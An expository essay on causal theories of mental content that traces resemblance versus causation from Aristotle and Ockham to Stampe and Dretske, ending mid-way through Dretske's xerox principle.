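# Causal accounts of what thoughts are about, and whether they can do without similarity

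## What it takes for a thought to be about something

A person can think about a dog, the weather, or a war that ended before she was born. In each case, something in her mind is about something outside it. Philosophers call this intentionality, which has no special connection with intending to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to a Latin term for being directed at something. In 1874 the Austrian thinker Franz Brentano treated intentionality as the distinguishing mark of mental phenomena, and philosophers still disagree about what it consists in.

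One old answer is that a thought is about what it resembles. Aristotle compared the senses to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring without the iron or gold, and later writers held that ideas are images of their objects. Causal theories, which took their modern form in the late 1970s, hold instead that a thought is about a dog because of how dogs act on the thinker. Philosophers disagree about whether causal theories can do without resemblance.

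Suppose a woman at a window sees a dog on the lawn. Light reflected from the dog enters her eye and forms an image on her retina. Cells there respond and send signals along the optic nerve to her brain, where they cause a pattern of neural firing. When that pattern occurs, she is thinking of a dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theorists start from cases like this, in which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause the inner states that represent them. But many effects, such as the warmth the sun produces in the lawn, are not about anything.

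D is a vehicle, meaning a physical state that has a content. Its content is what the thought is about and what it represents that thing as being, or equivalently, what would have to be true for the thought to be correct. When D occurs as a judgment about what is on the lawn, its content is roughly that a dog is there. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse, but D, unlike the dog, has a location in the skull and a rate of firing. Shea (2013) points out in *Naturalising Representational Content* that one could in principle describe every causal step from the retina to the woman's movements without mentioning content. Mentioning content adds the connection with her surroundings, which helps explain how she deals with them successfully.

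D is also a type, a repeatable kind of state. Each occurrence is a token of that type, such as one on Monday when the neighbour's spaniel crosses the lawn and another on Tuesday when a terrier does. The claim that dogs cause D is about the type, so it allows for an occasional token with some other cause.

### Meaning that can be false

Smoke rising from a forest means fire, and in this sense of "means" the sign cannot be false. If the smoke came from a film crew's smoke machine and there was no fire, then that smoke did not mean fire. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this natural meaning. He used the example of measles, where nobody can consistently say that a patient's spots meant measles but that the patient did not have it.

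Grice contrasted this with the bell on a bus. Three rings mean that the bus is full, but one can add without contradiction that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called this non-natural meaning. The conductor also meant something by the rings, or should have, whereas nobody has to mean anything by spots. And one can put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), which makes no sense for spots.

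Like the bell, a thought can be wrong. If a fox crosses the lawn at dusk and D occurs, the woman falsely thinks that a dog is there. This could not happen if D had only natural meaning, because a D that occurred without a dog would not mean dog. Yet causal theories start with the kind of relation that smoke has to fire, since smoke means fire only because fire produces it. Much of the work in these theories goes into getting from a relation that rules out falsehood to one that permits it.

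Unlike the bell, thoughts don't get their meaning from a convention. Three rings mean a full bus because people settled on that signal, as they did on "%" for percent and a red octagon for stopping at a junction. Philosophers call such meaning derived. No one ever assigned D to dogs, and the woman has never seen D. The word "dog" may well be about dogs because of what speakers think when they use it, but explaining the thoughts in the same way would be circular. Her concept of a dog calls up pictures of dogs, the sound of barking and a doggy smell. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that appealing to these only pushes the question back, because we would still have to explain what makes the pictures and the remembered smell about dogs. Some states must have meaning without borrowing it from other meaningful states, and causal theories are attempts to explain this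 underived meaning.

The two distinctions divide signs differently. Grice preferred his own to the older contrast between natural and conventional signs partly because some gestures have non-natural meaning without any ordinary convention behind them. On causal theories, thoughts are another such case, because they can be false but do not depend on any agreement.

Grice's positive account cannot explain D because it relies on intentions, which are already about something. For Grice, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognition of that intention. A naturalistic account uses no notion of meaning, reference or intention among its premises. Shea is slightly stricter and asks for explanatory links between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. He also requires that content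 could not differ without a physical difference in the thinker or the surroundings.

Grice considered a causal account of signs, taken from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, and rejected it. On that account, a sign has meaning if, after suitable conditioning, it tends to produce some attitude in hearers and tends to result from that attitude in speakers. But many people put on a tail coat when they expect to go to a dance, and onlookers who see the coat expect the same, yet the coat does not mean, in the way the bell does, that its wearer is going to a dance. One can exclude this case by requiring the conditioning to come from the sign's use in communication, but then the account presupposes what it was meant to explain. This argument is about communication, so it does not refute causal theories of thought. But its lesson applies to them too, because a dependable causal link, even one running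 in both directions, is not enough for meaning that can be false.

### What any account must allow for

One widely accepted demand is that a representation must be able to be wrong. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, illustrates this demand with a toy theory that, he says, no one has ever endorsed, on which a representation has a certain content if and only if that content is what causes it. Suppose a hidden red bulb lights a white wall, so that the wall sets off the same inner state as a red wall in ordinary light. On the toy theory, the state means "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb", and the viewer has made no mistake. Likewise, the fox at dusk becomes one more thing that D correctly represents. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem, and it has driven most of the later development of causal theories.

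A theorist cannot avoid this problem by denying that thoughts can be wrong, because errors explain why people and animals fail. In Shea's examples, a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight, and a rat whose brain cells register the wrong location sets off in the wrong direction and fails to reach its food. Such cases are puzzling because the error lies in how the inner state relates to the outside world. The cells may drive the rat's legs exactly as they would if the rat were at the location they register.

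A thought must also be about one thing and not its look-alike. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern causal tradition, considered a photograph of one of two identical twins, called Judy and Trudy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, and may be a poor likeness of both, but it is a photograph of Judy if Judy was the one in front of the camera. Likewise, the woman's thought about the spaniel on her lawn is not also about its indistinguishable littermate two streets away. Causal theories are most persuasive in such cases. They have more trouble when the rival candidates are part of the same encounter. The spaniel is a dog, a brown thing and a furry thing, and it affects the brain only through light on the retina, so an account has to explain why D is about dogs and not about brown things, furry things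 or patterns of light on the retina.

Aboutness also has a direction, since D represents the dog but the dog does not represent D. Causation has a direction too, though it runs the opposite way, from dog to brain. Resemblance has none, because if one thing is like another, the second is also like the first. A resemblance theorist must therefore explain the direction of aboutness in some other way.

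Thoughts can also be about things that are absent or do not exist. Shea's list includes the apple in his rucksack, a mountain in Tibet, the explosion of the sun and Harry Potter. Some of these are much harder for a causal account to explain than others. The apple has acted on its owner's eyes, and the mountain has acted on travellers and cameras whose reports and pictures reach people who never go there. The explosion of the sun has not yet caused anything, and Harry Potter never will, although books about him have caused many thoughts. An account's success in explaining thoughts about the apple is therefore weak evidence that it can explain thoughts about Harry Potter.

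### Two questions about representation

So far the question has been why D is about dogs, but one can also ask why D is about anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the representational status question (what makes a state a representation?) from the content-determination question (what gives a representation its particular content?), and notes that the debate has focused more on the second.

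Martínez gives examples of differences in status and in content. On status, many scientists are willing to count activity in the early visual areas of the brain as representation, but very few would say the same of the colour of neurons or the state of a single ion channel. On content, given that certain cells in the hippocampus do represent, most researchers believe that they represent places and not days of the week. Tree rings show that a plausible content doesn't guarantee the status of a representation. Their number depends on the tree's age, and a forester can read the age off them, but nothing in the tree uses the rings. A common view is that a representation must be *for* something, in that one mechanism produces it and another uses it, as D might lead the woman to open the door and call the dog.

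Shea declines to separate the two questions, and his theory is meant to answer both at once. Neither question has a settled answer. In their *Editors’ introduction* to a journal issue on the topic, Artiga and Martínez (2025) report nothing close to a consensus on what "representation" refers to, or on whether it refers to anything. The distinction is still useful for discussing similarity, because similarity might help answer one question but not the other. Someone could hold that an inner state counts as a representation because it belongs to a sort of inner map, but that causes alone determine which territory the map represents.

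### Three ways similarity can enter

"Similarity" covers two different relations. One is first-order resemblance, in which two things share properties. A wax figure, for example, shares its height and the width of its nose with the man it portrays. D shares almost no properties with the dog, since neurons are not furry and do not bark.

Structural similarity is a weaker requirement. Two sets of items are structurally similar when the items in one can be paired with items in the other so that relations in the first match relations in the second. The formal notion behind this is isomorphism. On a map, for example, dots that are closer together stand for towns that are closer together, even though dots are nothing like towns. A brain could have this sort of similarity to animals without sharing physical features such as fur. Suppose the firing pattern for dogs is more like the pattern for wolves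 than like the pattern for teapots. The differences among the patterns then roughly match the differences among dogs, wolves and teapots. Only a set of states can have such a structure, so D, taken alone as a single undivided item, has none.

Similarity might be part of what makes a thought about its object. On this view, a mental state D is about dogs at least partly because D resembles dogs, or because D's place among other mental states resembles the place of dogs among other things. Without that resemblance, D would no longer be about dogs.

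Similarity can also be a by-product. A footprint has the shape of a foot because a foot pressed it into the mud, but it is the footprint of the person who trod there, even if somebody else has the same shoes. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, finds this pattern in the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, which ties content to biological function but seems to rely heavily on similarity. A favourite example of hers is the honeybee's dance, in which a bee signals to others how far to fly for nectar by the number of waggles. In Shea's illustration, one waggle goes with 300 metres, two with 150 and three with 100, an orderly match between dances and distances. He then scrambles the list, so that one waggle goes with 75 metres, two with 300 and three with 60. If bees had evolved to respond to the dances in that way, and had found nectar at those distances often enough, Millikan's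 theory would give the dances the scrambled contents. The history of successful foraging fixes what each dance means, and the mapping is a result of this. Shea concludes that the existence of the mapping does not help explain what determines content.

A third sort of likeness holds among the things thought about. Dogs resemble one another, which may be why a state formed by the woman's childhood encounters with a few dogs also applies to a dog she has never met. But this likeness is between one dog and another, not between a thought and a dog. It also doesn't create representation by itself. The philosopher Nelson Goodman remarked that cars off one assembly line are very alike, yet none of them is a picture of the others.

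A causal account depends on resemblance between thought and thing only if resemblance plays the first role. A causal theorist can accept a resemblance that is a by-product of causation, because the content would stay the same if the resemblance were removed and the causes that fix content remained. She can also rely on the fact that dogs resemble one another while denying that anything in the brain resembles a dog in any respect that matters to content.

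When causation and similarity always occur together, it is hard to tell whether the similarity contributes anything or is only a by-product. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, examines this problem using the thermostat, which the causal theorist Fred Dretske had used as a simple case of representation. Changes in room temperature bend a metal strip, which at a certain point closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. The air causes the bending, but the degrees of bend also line up in order with the degrees of temperature. O'Brien argues that the furnace would still come on when it should if the bend just happened to match the temperature, without the air causing it, but not if the air heated the strip without changing its shape. He concludes that the correspondence, a structural similarity, explains the thermostat's success, and that the causal link matters only as the means of producing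 it.

The thermostat argument is a good argument about what runs the furnace. It becomes an argument about content only with the further premise, which O'Brien accepts, that whatever gives a state its content must also explain the behaviour the state produces. Even with that premise, similarity alone doesn't determine which room's temperature the thermostat's strip represents. If two rooms happen to warm and cool together, the strip matches the air in both equally well. O'Brien replies that the thermostat's behaviour ties the strip to the air around it, and that similarity then settles which temperature each bend represents. On his view, similarity helps fix the content but is not enough by itself.

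## Resemblance between thought and thing, and the case against it

Philosophers combined causation and resemblance long before anyone proposed replacing resemblance with causation. Medieval Aristotelians taught that a sheep acts on the air, which acts on the eye, and that a likeness of the sheep travels along this chain. They called the likeness a *species*, Latin for a thing's look. In their account, it passes from the eye to an inner faculty that combines input from the senses and forms an image, and the intellect abstracts from this image what all sheep have in common.

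King (2007), in *Rethinking Representation in the Middle Ages*, separates four explanations of how a thought represents a thing, which scholastic writers often ran together. Socrates' thought of a sheep might represent the sheep because it has the same form as the sheep, resembles it, was caused by it, or works as a sort of inner word for sheep. A thing's form is roughly what makes it the kind of thing it is. Tweedale, in *Representation in Scholastic Epistemology*, points out that images and likenesses are not prominent in Aristotle's psychological works, and that his leading idea was that the same form exists in the thing and in the mind that knows it.

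When Socrates looks at a sheep, all four conditions may hold, so the ordinary case cannot show which of them makes his thought a thought about the sheep. But some medieval thinkers, Bonaventure among them, held that God can put a form into the intellect directly. King infers that on the shared-form account a thought is about whatever has that form, no matter how the form got into the mind. Unlike the shape of a footprint, the likeness then fixes what the thought is about, and the causal chain is just a dispensable way for the form to reach the mind.

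It is hard to see how the form of a sheep could be in a soul without turning the soul into a sheep. Thomas Aquinas answered that the form is in the soul in a different way, "spiritually" or "intentionally". He had a precedent in physics, where the colour of a fleece crosses the air to reach the eye without colouring the air. The same answer helped with another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation in Medieval Philosophy* illustrates with daffodils. If a thought represents the daffodils because it shares their form, why don't the daffodils represent the thought? Aquinas could reply that the form is really present in the flowers and only intentionally present in the mind. But colour is intentionally present in the air too, so the air ought to represent the colour. Aquinas seems to have accepted this, writing that air and water are perceptive of colour.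 King objects that Aquinas never explained what intentional presence is.

Others took likeness more literally. William Crathorn held that a soul seeing a colour really becomes coloured, and Robert Holcot retorted that Crathorn's soul must be a chameleon. Most scholastics preferred to compare thoughts to pictures. The shades in a grey sketch of a cream-coloured sheep correspond to the sheep's colours by some rule, even though the sketch is not cream. King remarks that such a rule preserves what the medievals called form and people now call structure, so structural similarity is an old idea. He adds that no medieval writer worked out what the rules for the mind would be.

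### Ockham's two whitenesses

In the early fourteenth century, William of Ockham argued that no likeness, however exact, could explain a thought about one particular thing. If two white patches are exactly the same shade, a mental likeness of one is equally a likeness of the other, yet a person can see and think about just one of them. Something other than likeness must therefore determine which patch the thought is about. Ockham repeated the argument with two equal amounts of heat and with two men. He answered that such an awareness is of a single thing "because it is naturally caused by only one and not by the other" (translation given in Brower-Toland, *Causation and Mental Content*, 2017).

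Ockham limited this answer to what he called intuitive cognition, the direct awareness of an individual that one has in perceiving it. He rejected likeness as the explanation of which individual a thought is about, but kept it as part of his account of general concepts. A likeness fits many things equally well, which is a defect in a thought about this spaniel but seems to be an advantage in a thought about dogs. Interpreters disagree about how much likeness contributes to general concepts. Brower-Toland notes that some have read Ockham as letting causation alone fix their content, while others think likeness also plays a role.

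Ockham also faced an objection from his own theology. God can produce directly anything that God produces through creatures, so God could give someone an awareness of a white patch without any patch acting on her. Ockham replied that the awareness would be of whichever patch would have caused it in the ordinary course of nature. *Intuition, Externalism, and Direct Reference in Ockham* (Brower-Toland 2007) argues that such cases tell against reading him as a modern causal theorist, because the same state could occur without any causal contact with its object. Brower-Toland's main opponent, Claude Panaccio, replies that God's ordering of nature determines which patch would have been the cause, so content still depends on something outside the thinker. Either way, Ockham's argument against likeness stands, because likeness cannot determine which of two exactly similar patches a thought is about.

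King thinks the argument also works against structural correspondence. A rule for turning sheep into sketches does not generally allow one to work back from a sketch to a single sheep. Even if it did, one would have to know the rule, which the sketch does not contain. A grey drawing could be a monochrome drawing of a cream sheep or a full-colour drawing of a grey one.

### Descartes, Locke, Hume and Berkeley

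In *Optics* (1637), Descartes accepted that there are pictures in the eye, which can be seen by looking into the eye of a dead animal. He thought that they pass into the brain and keep some resemblance to their objects. But he denied that the resemblance explains perception, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain" to look at the picture. He thought instead that movements in the brain act on the soul, and that nature has ordained which sensations they produce. A blow to the eye makes a person see flashes in the dark, and the same force applied to the ear might make her hear a sound. When she sees circles and squares, the pictures in her eye usually contain ovals and rhombuses. Descartes compared light to the resistance that a blind man feels through his stick. The man can feel a stone without anything resembling it travelling up the stick to his hand.

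The remark about inner eyes rules out a likeness that someone inside the head has to notice, but not one that has effects without a viewer, as the bend of a thermostat's metal strip does in O'Brien's example. The ovals show only that the picture and the object can differ in shape. A tilted circle projects an oval onto a surface, so there is still a systematic correspondence between the two.

Descartes also observed that words bring things to mind without resembling them. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that all representation requires resemblance. It is less decisive against the claim that thought does, because words derive their meaning from thought, and someone could hold that only underived meaning requires resemblance. Descartes would have replied that nature can set up signs as well as people can, but a naturalist then has to explain what it is for nature to set up a sign.

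In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argued that ideas of what he called primary qualities, such as shape, size and motion, resemble those qualities in things, but that ideas of secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and warmth, do not. A fire that feels warm from across the room hurts at close range. Nobody thinks the pain is in the fire, so Locke asked why anyone should think the warmth is. Wallis (2012), in a survey of causal theories, therefore attributes two theories to Locke, one based on similarity for shape and one much like a modern causal theory for colour. Elsewhere in the *Essay*, Locke went further and wrote that ideas serve us equally well as marks for telling things apart whether they are "constant effects" of those things or "exact resemblances" of them. If that is right, the resemblance between an idea of roundness and round things may be a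 by-product, because the idea would mark them just as well without it.

David Hume held that our ideas are fainter copies of impressions, his term for sensations and feelings as we first have them. Copying involves both causation and likeness, and the causation runs from impression to idea. We give a child the idea of scarlet by showing the child something scarlet, and nobody tries to produce the sensation by starting from the idea. However, impressions are in the mind just as ideas are, so copying alone does not connect an idea of a dog with a dog.

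Hume seems to have meant the likeness literally. In The Brains Blog's *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas*, Anne Jaap Jacobson argues that for Hume an idea of a triangle is itself triangular. This would explain why he thought abstract ideas impossible. A triangular idea must have either equal or unequal angles, so it is an idea of one sort of triangle and not of triangles in general. Ockham, by contrast, complained that likenesses are always general. Both have a point. By itself, a likeness can't single out one triangle, because it fits every triangle that shares its features, and it can't cover all triangles, because some lack those features.

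George Berkeley wrote in 1710 that an idea can be like nothing but an idea, and so denied that ideas resemble material things. If our ideas are copies of outside originals, he argued, either we can perceive the originals or we cannot. If we can, they are ideas, since ideas are all that we perceive. If we cannot, a colour must be like something invisible, which Berkeley thought made no sense. He concluded that there are no material originals. Someone who is sure that there are can instead conclude that ideas represent them by some means other than resemblance.

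Most philosophers today would reject Berkeley's premise that we perceive only ideas. His other premise, that an idea cannot resemble an invisible original, is plausible if likeness means sharing a quality we can sense, but it does not apply to structural similarity. For example, sounds seem louder as the vibrations in the air grow wider, so the order of the sensations matches the order of the vibrations, even though the width of a vibration is not itself loud.

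### The modern arguments

By the 1980s many philosophers thought the resemblance theory had been refuted. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, wrote that there had only ever been two sorts of naturalistic theory of representation, one based on resemblance and one on causation, and that the resemblance theory was certainly wrong. One of his reasons was that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not, an argument Nelson Goodman had made well known in *Languages of Art* (1968). If a portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles him, then he also resembles the portrait, but he does not represent it. So one thing can resemble another without representing it. Goodman added that everything resembles itself perfectly, while hardly anything represents itself.

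These arguments show that resemblance is not sufficient for representation, but it may still be necessary, or one ingredient among several. Being a sibling is also symmetrical, yet it is necessary for being an older sister, and the difference in age supplies the direction. Structural similarity is likewise not sufficient, though it too may be necessary or an ingredient. An isomorphism holds in both directions, and every structure is isomorphic to itself. Looser mappings can run one way, as when a single dot stands for a village of houses, but such mappings also hold between things that represent nothing.

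Fodor's other reason was that some thoughts are about one particular thing. The concept *this tiger* represents a single tiger, but another tiger could resemble it exactly. If resemblance were sufficient, the concept would represent both. Ockham had made the same point with whitenesses, and Stampe with a photograph of Judy that fits her twin equally well. Causation differs between the two tigers, because if one left a set of prints, the other did not. Structural similarity has the same problem as ordinary likeness, since an accurate street plan of a town would fit an exact duplicate equally well.

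Close resemblance does not seem to be necessary either, since a photograph of Judy can be a poor likeness of her. But even a blurred photograph preserves some of the arrangement of light and dark in her face. If the film were so overexposed that the print came out blank, many people would hesitate to call it a photograph of her, even though light from Judy had acted on the film. So a photograph may need to preserve some structure, although that structure cannot settle which twin is in it. Whether thoughts must also preserve some structure of what they are about is a further question.

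Likeness can also leave open what the subject of a picture is doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a man walking up a hill, which looks just like a picture of a man walking backwards down it. The thought that a man is walking up a hill is not ambiguous in this way.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined an ant crawling across sand and leaving a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no intention of drawing anyone. Putnam concluded that the line does not depict Churchill, so resemblance is not enough for depiction. He then applied this conclusion to mental images. In his example, people on a planet without trees find a sheet with spilled paint that happens to look like a tree, and they form a mental image exactly like the one a person on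 Earth has when thinking of a tree. Putnam held that their image does not represent trees.

Like the symmetry argument, this one challenges the claim that similarity is sufficient for representation. It applies fully to structural similarity, because the ant's line resembles Churchill's face only in the arrangement of the features, not in colour, size or material.

Such accidents are common, since any two objects have some property in common. Fodor suggested that one might wonder whether resemblance is part of the natural order at all or only in the eye of the beholder. Matches between structures are even easier to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that one can always find some relations that match if there are enough items to relate. Jacobson raised this worry in the discussion below her post on The Brains Blog, asking whether everything would end up being about everything.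 A commenter replied that a model is also *supposed* to resemble its object, but he admitted that even this is too weak. A city dweller who hates skyscrapers might trim a hedge to the exact outline of the skyline to hide it, and the hedge would not represent the skyline. He therefore also required that something use the likeness, for example to guide action or fill in missing information. Resemblance remains part of this account, but much of the explanation now rests on purpose and use.

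Another argument challenges the claim that resemblance is necessary. If a state had to share the properties it represents, D could not represent a dog, since it has almost none of a dog's properties. Some areas of the visual cortex roughly preserve the layout of the image on the retina, but this does not explain how we represent colour, let alone prices or next Tuesday. So first-order resemblance is not necessary for thought, unless one accepts Crathorn's view. The argument does not apply to structural similarity, which does not require shared properties, and this is why modern defenders of similarity have turned to structure. However, structural similarity is easier to meet by accident, so accounts based on it must add even more to rule out cases like Putnam's ant.

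Fodor did grant that resemblance has one advantage over causation, since a picture can resemble a unicorn but no unicorn has ever caused anything. Causation is also not sufficient for representation. The sun warms a lawn, but the warm lawn does not represent the sun. Fodor's arguments show that resemblance alone cannot explain what thoughts are about, but they do not show that a causal theory can explain it without resemblance.

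### Adding a user

O'Brien accepts that resemblance is symmetrical but denies that representation is a relation between just two things. He follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign stands for something *to* somebody. Representation therefore relates a vehicle, an object, and a user whom the vehicle affects in some way. The *Mona Lisa* makes viewers think of a dark-haired woman with a faint smile, partly because it resembles one. The woman does not represent the painting, because nobody uses her to think about it.

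A theory of thought cannot say that the vehicle produces a thought in the user, because it would then be explaining thoughts with more thoughts. O'Brien appeals to behaviour instead. D represents the dog on the lawn because D disposes the woman to act in certain ways towards the dog, such as opening the door and calling it. The dog does not dispose anything to act towards D in a corresponding way. The user therefore supplies the direction that resemblance lacks, so the symmetry argument does not rule out resemblance as one ingredient of representation.

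Ben Blumson defends a related view of pictures. According to *Resemblance and Representation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he bases his account on Grice's theory of meaning and gives resemblance the role in depiction that convention has in language. This may work for paintings, but Grice's theory presupposes people's intentions, an assumption O'Brien's appeal to behaviour is meant to avoid.

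Putnam's ant is a harder case for the three-term view than the Duke's portrait. A passer-by who sees the line may well think of Churchill, perhaps because the line resembles him. O'Brien could accept that the line represents Churchill to her, which contradicts Putnam's verdict, or he could add a condition on how the line was made, which would make representation depend on causal history again. The first option is not absurd for marks in the sand, but for thoughts it would mean that an inner state whose structure was entirely accidental could be about whatever its owner then used it to deal with.

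O'Brien himself raises another difficulty. If the woman's dispositions towards the dog make D about the dog, they may settle the content by themselves, leaving resemblance no role. He replies that the dispositions need explaining. The painting would not affect viewers as it does without the likeness, and he holds that an inner state, too, can guide behaviour towards its object only because its structure corresponds to the object's. A critic can accept all this and still say that the woman's dealings with the dog fix the content, while resemblance explains how she manages them.

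Adding a user does not distinguish the twins either. While the spaniel is on the lawn, the woman calls and beckons to that dog because it is the one in front of her. Suppose she thinks of it a week later, when the spaniel and its indistinguishable littermate are both away. She would treat either dog the same way if it came to the door, and D resembles both equally. Her thought is still connected to the spaniel because she saw the spaniel and has never met the littermate.

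## The first causal theories: causes, isomorphism and information

The causal history of the woman's thought can explain why it is about the spaniel and not the littermate. It does not yet explain why she thinks of the spaniel as a dog, which is the part of her thought that could be mistaken. In his 1977 paper, *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation*, Stampe proposed an answer to both questions that included structural similarity. Fred Dretske proposed an answer without it in his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

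### Stampe and the tree stump

Stampe began by observing that beliefs help people get what they want. Beliefs could hardly do this unless they generally fitted the world, and he thought the fit could not be an accident. He took the natural explanation to be that the world causes the beliefs.

One of Stampe's main examples was a tree stump, which usually has one ring for each year of the tree's life. He described this as a relation between properties, in which the tree's age causes the stump to have a certain number of rings. He also required that the stump would not have had that number if the tree had been a different age, which is why someone can learn the age by counting the rings. Philosophers call this kind of reliable, lawful dependence covariation.

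The cause settles which object the rings represent. If a neighbouring tree was equally old, the rings match its age just as well, but they represent only the age of the tree they grew in, just as a photograph shows only the twin who stood in front of the camera. Stampe also discussed a photocopier. A reader can learn from one copy of a letter what is on the other copies, but the copy represents only the original, because the other copies did not cause it.

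Stampe distinguished what the rings represent, the tree's age, from what they represent that age *as being*. He took the thing represented to be a quantity, such as the age of a tree, a temperature or the price of beans, and held that it is the actual cause of the representation. The representation attributes to the quantity the value it would have if the representation were accurate. A naturalistic theory can't take the notion of accuracy for granted, so Stampe explained it through what he called fidelity conditions, under which the process that produces the representation works well. For tree rings, these include the absence of drought. A stump with forty rings represents its tree as forty years old because that is the age that would cause forty rings if the fidelity conditions held.

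Suppose a tree lived for forty years, but one year was so dry that no ring grew, leaving thirty-nine rings in its stump. The tree's real age, together with the drought, caused that number, so the rings are about the age of this tree. But without a drought, a tree would have thirty-nine rings only if it were thirty-nine years old. The stump therefore misrepresents the tree's age as thirty-nine. The actual cause determines what the rings are about, and a hypothetical cause determines what age they represent. Error is possible because the two causes can differ.

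Such failures do happen. WSL's *Some tree rings only grow partially* describes a disc of wood in which poor growth, probably because of a cold summer, left a ring that does not go all the way round the trunk. The number of rings counted therefore depends on which line one follows from the centre to the bark. Researchers find missing rings by comparing the growth patterns of many trees from the same site.

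It is less clear what makes a cold or dry year a breach of the fidelity conditions. Stampe remarked that, even in normal conditions, borers or an evil tree demon might produce the rings. Fodor asked why, in that case, droughts should count as abnormal and borers should not. A forester could answer that she wants to know the tree's age and that both make it harder to learn from the rings. The theory can't use that answer, because wanting to know something is already a state with content. It also can't define the fidelity conditions as those in which the rings are correct, since the conditions were supposed to explain correctness. Stampe thought that one has to refer to the function of whatever produces the representation. This may be promising for eyes and brains, but trees do not seem to grow rings in order to record their age.

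### What the isomorphism contributes

Stampe kept structural similarity in his causal theory. He started from the picture theory in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), on which a proposition represents a state of affairs by sharing its structure. Because isomorphism is symmetric, Stampe concluded that the picture theory was incomplete. He later wrote in correspondence with the philosopher Fred Adams that "what was missing was causation". In his theory, a causal relation between the properties of the represented object and those of the representation establishes an isomorphism.

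One can test whether the isomorphism contributes anything by varying it and the causal link separately. The example of the equally old tree next to the stump shows that isomorphism is not enough without the causal link.

An imaginary tree species could keep the causal link between age and rings but lose the match. By some odd but lawful chemistry, its trunks might have twelve rings at forty years, fifty-seven at forty-one and three at forty-two, so that more rings no longer went with more years. Each number of rings would still have an age that would cause it in the right conditions, so Stampe's rule would still assign it a content, and twelve rings would mean forty years. Shea's scrambled bee dances gave the same result for Millikan's theory. Stampe's rule does still need different ages to produce different numbers of rings. If every trunk had twelve rings whatever its age, twelve rings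 would not represent any particular age. But this pairing comes with the causal dependence, so Stampe does not need to add it.

Under Stampe's causal rule, a picture with many parts needs only a pairing between its points and the parts of what it shows, and need not preserve their arrangement. A photograph of Judy shows her eyes above her mouth, but a camera could shuffle the points of the image in a fixed way. Nobody would recognise Judy in the result, and the preserved arrangement matters a great deal to people who use photographs. But each point would still depend on a particular part of her face, so Stampe's rule would assign the shuffled image the same content.

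The isomorphism also doesn't distinguish representations from other effects, because the warmth of a sunlit lawn corresponds to the strength of the sunshine much as a tree's rings correspond to years. The similarity in Stampe's theory looks like a by-product of the causes, although he thought he was completing a theory based on similarity.

### How much information, and what information

Dretske based content on an informational connection instead of a causal one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. He took the idea from the mathematical theory of communication, which the American engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon wanted to measure how much information a channel such as a telegraph line can carry. He set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", in a passage that Adams quotes in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (2003). Dretske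 therefore had to add an account of what a signal conveys.

In his best-known example, eight employees have to pick one of themselves for an unpleasant job and send their boss a note with the name. Suppose they draw lots, so that all eight are equally likely to lose. The theory measures information in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Going from eight people to one takes three halvings, so the draw generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. (In general, an outcome with probability *p* generates log₂ 1/*p* bits, so less likely outcomes generate more.) If the employees always write the loser's name, the note carries all 3 bits to the boss.

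Now suppose the employees want to protect Shirley, so they agree to write "Herman" if either Herman or Shirley loses. The boss can still be certain who lost if the note has any other name on it. A note with "Herman" on it leaves two equally likely candidates, and so 1 bit of uncertainty. The boss will get that note in two cases out of eight, so the average loss of information is 2/8 × 1 = 0.25 bits. Communication theorists call this loss equivocation. The notes now carry an average of 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 bits.

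An engineer might be happy with an average of 2.75 bits out of 3, but the average doesn't show that the boss can no longer learn from the note that Herman lost. Dretske stressed that one can average amounts of information but not contents. Even for a single note, the amount does not identify the content. Adams imagines a clerk who mistakenly puts "Tony" on a form when Susan got the job. If eight names were equally likely to go on the form, the name generates 3 bits of information, but none of it is about who got the job.

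Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives his definition of content. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

P(*s* is F, given *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is F, given *k* alone) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. When the employees are honest, the probability that Herman lost is 1/8 before the note arrives and 1 afterwards, so the note carries the information that he lost. Under the agreement about Shirley, it rises only to 1/2. The note then does not carry that information, even if Herman really did lose. It carries the information that Herman or Shirley lost.

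Knowledge is a state with content, so referring to it might seem to break the naturalistic rules. Dretske includes it because the same signal can carry more information for someone who knows more. In his chess example, the message that a knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another only for a player who has ruled out the remaining squares. But that player's knowledge came from earlier signals, and the definition applies to those signals too. Dretske holds that *k* drops out in the end, leaving only probabilities.

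### Chains and certainty

Dretske insists on a probability of 1 largely because information travels along chains. When the woman sees the dog, information about it has to pass through many links to reach her brain. Dretske therefore adopts what he calls the xerox principle, after the photocopier. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too.

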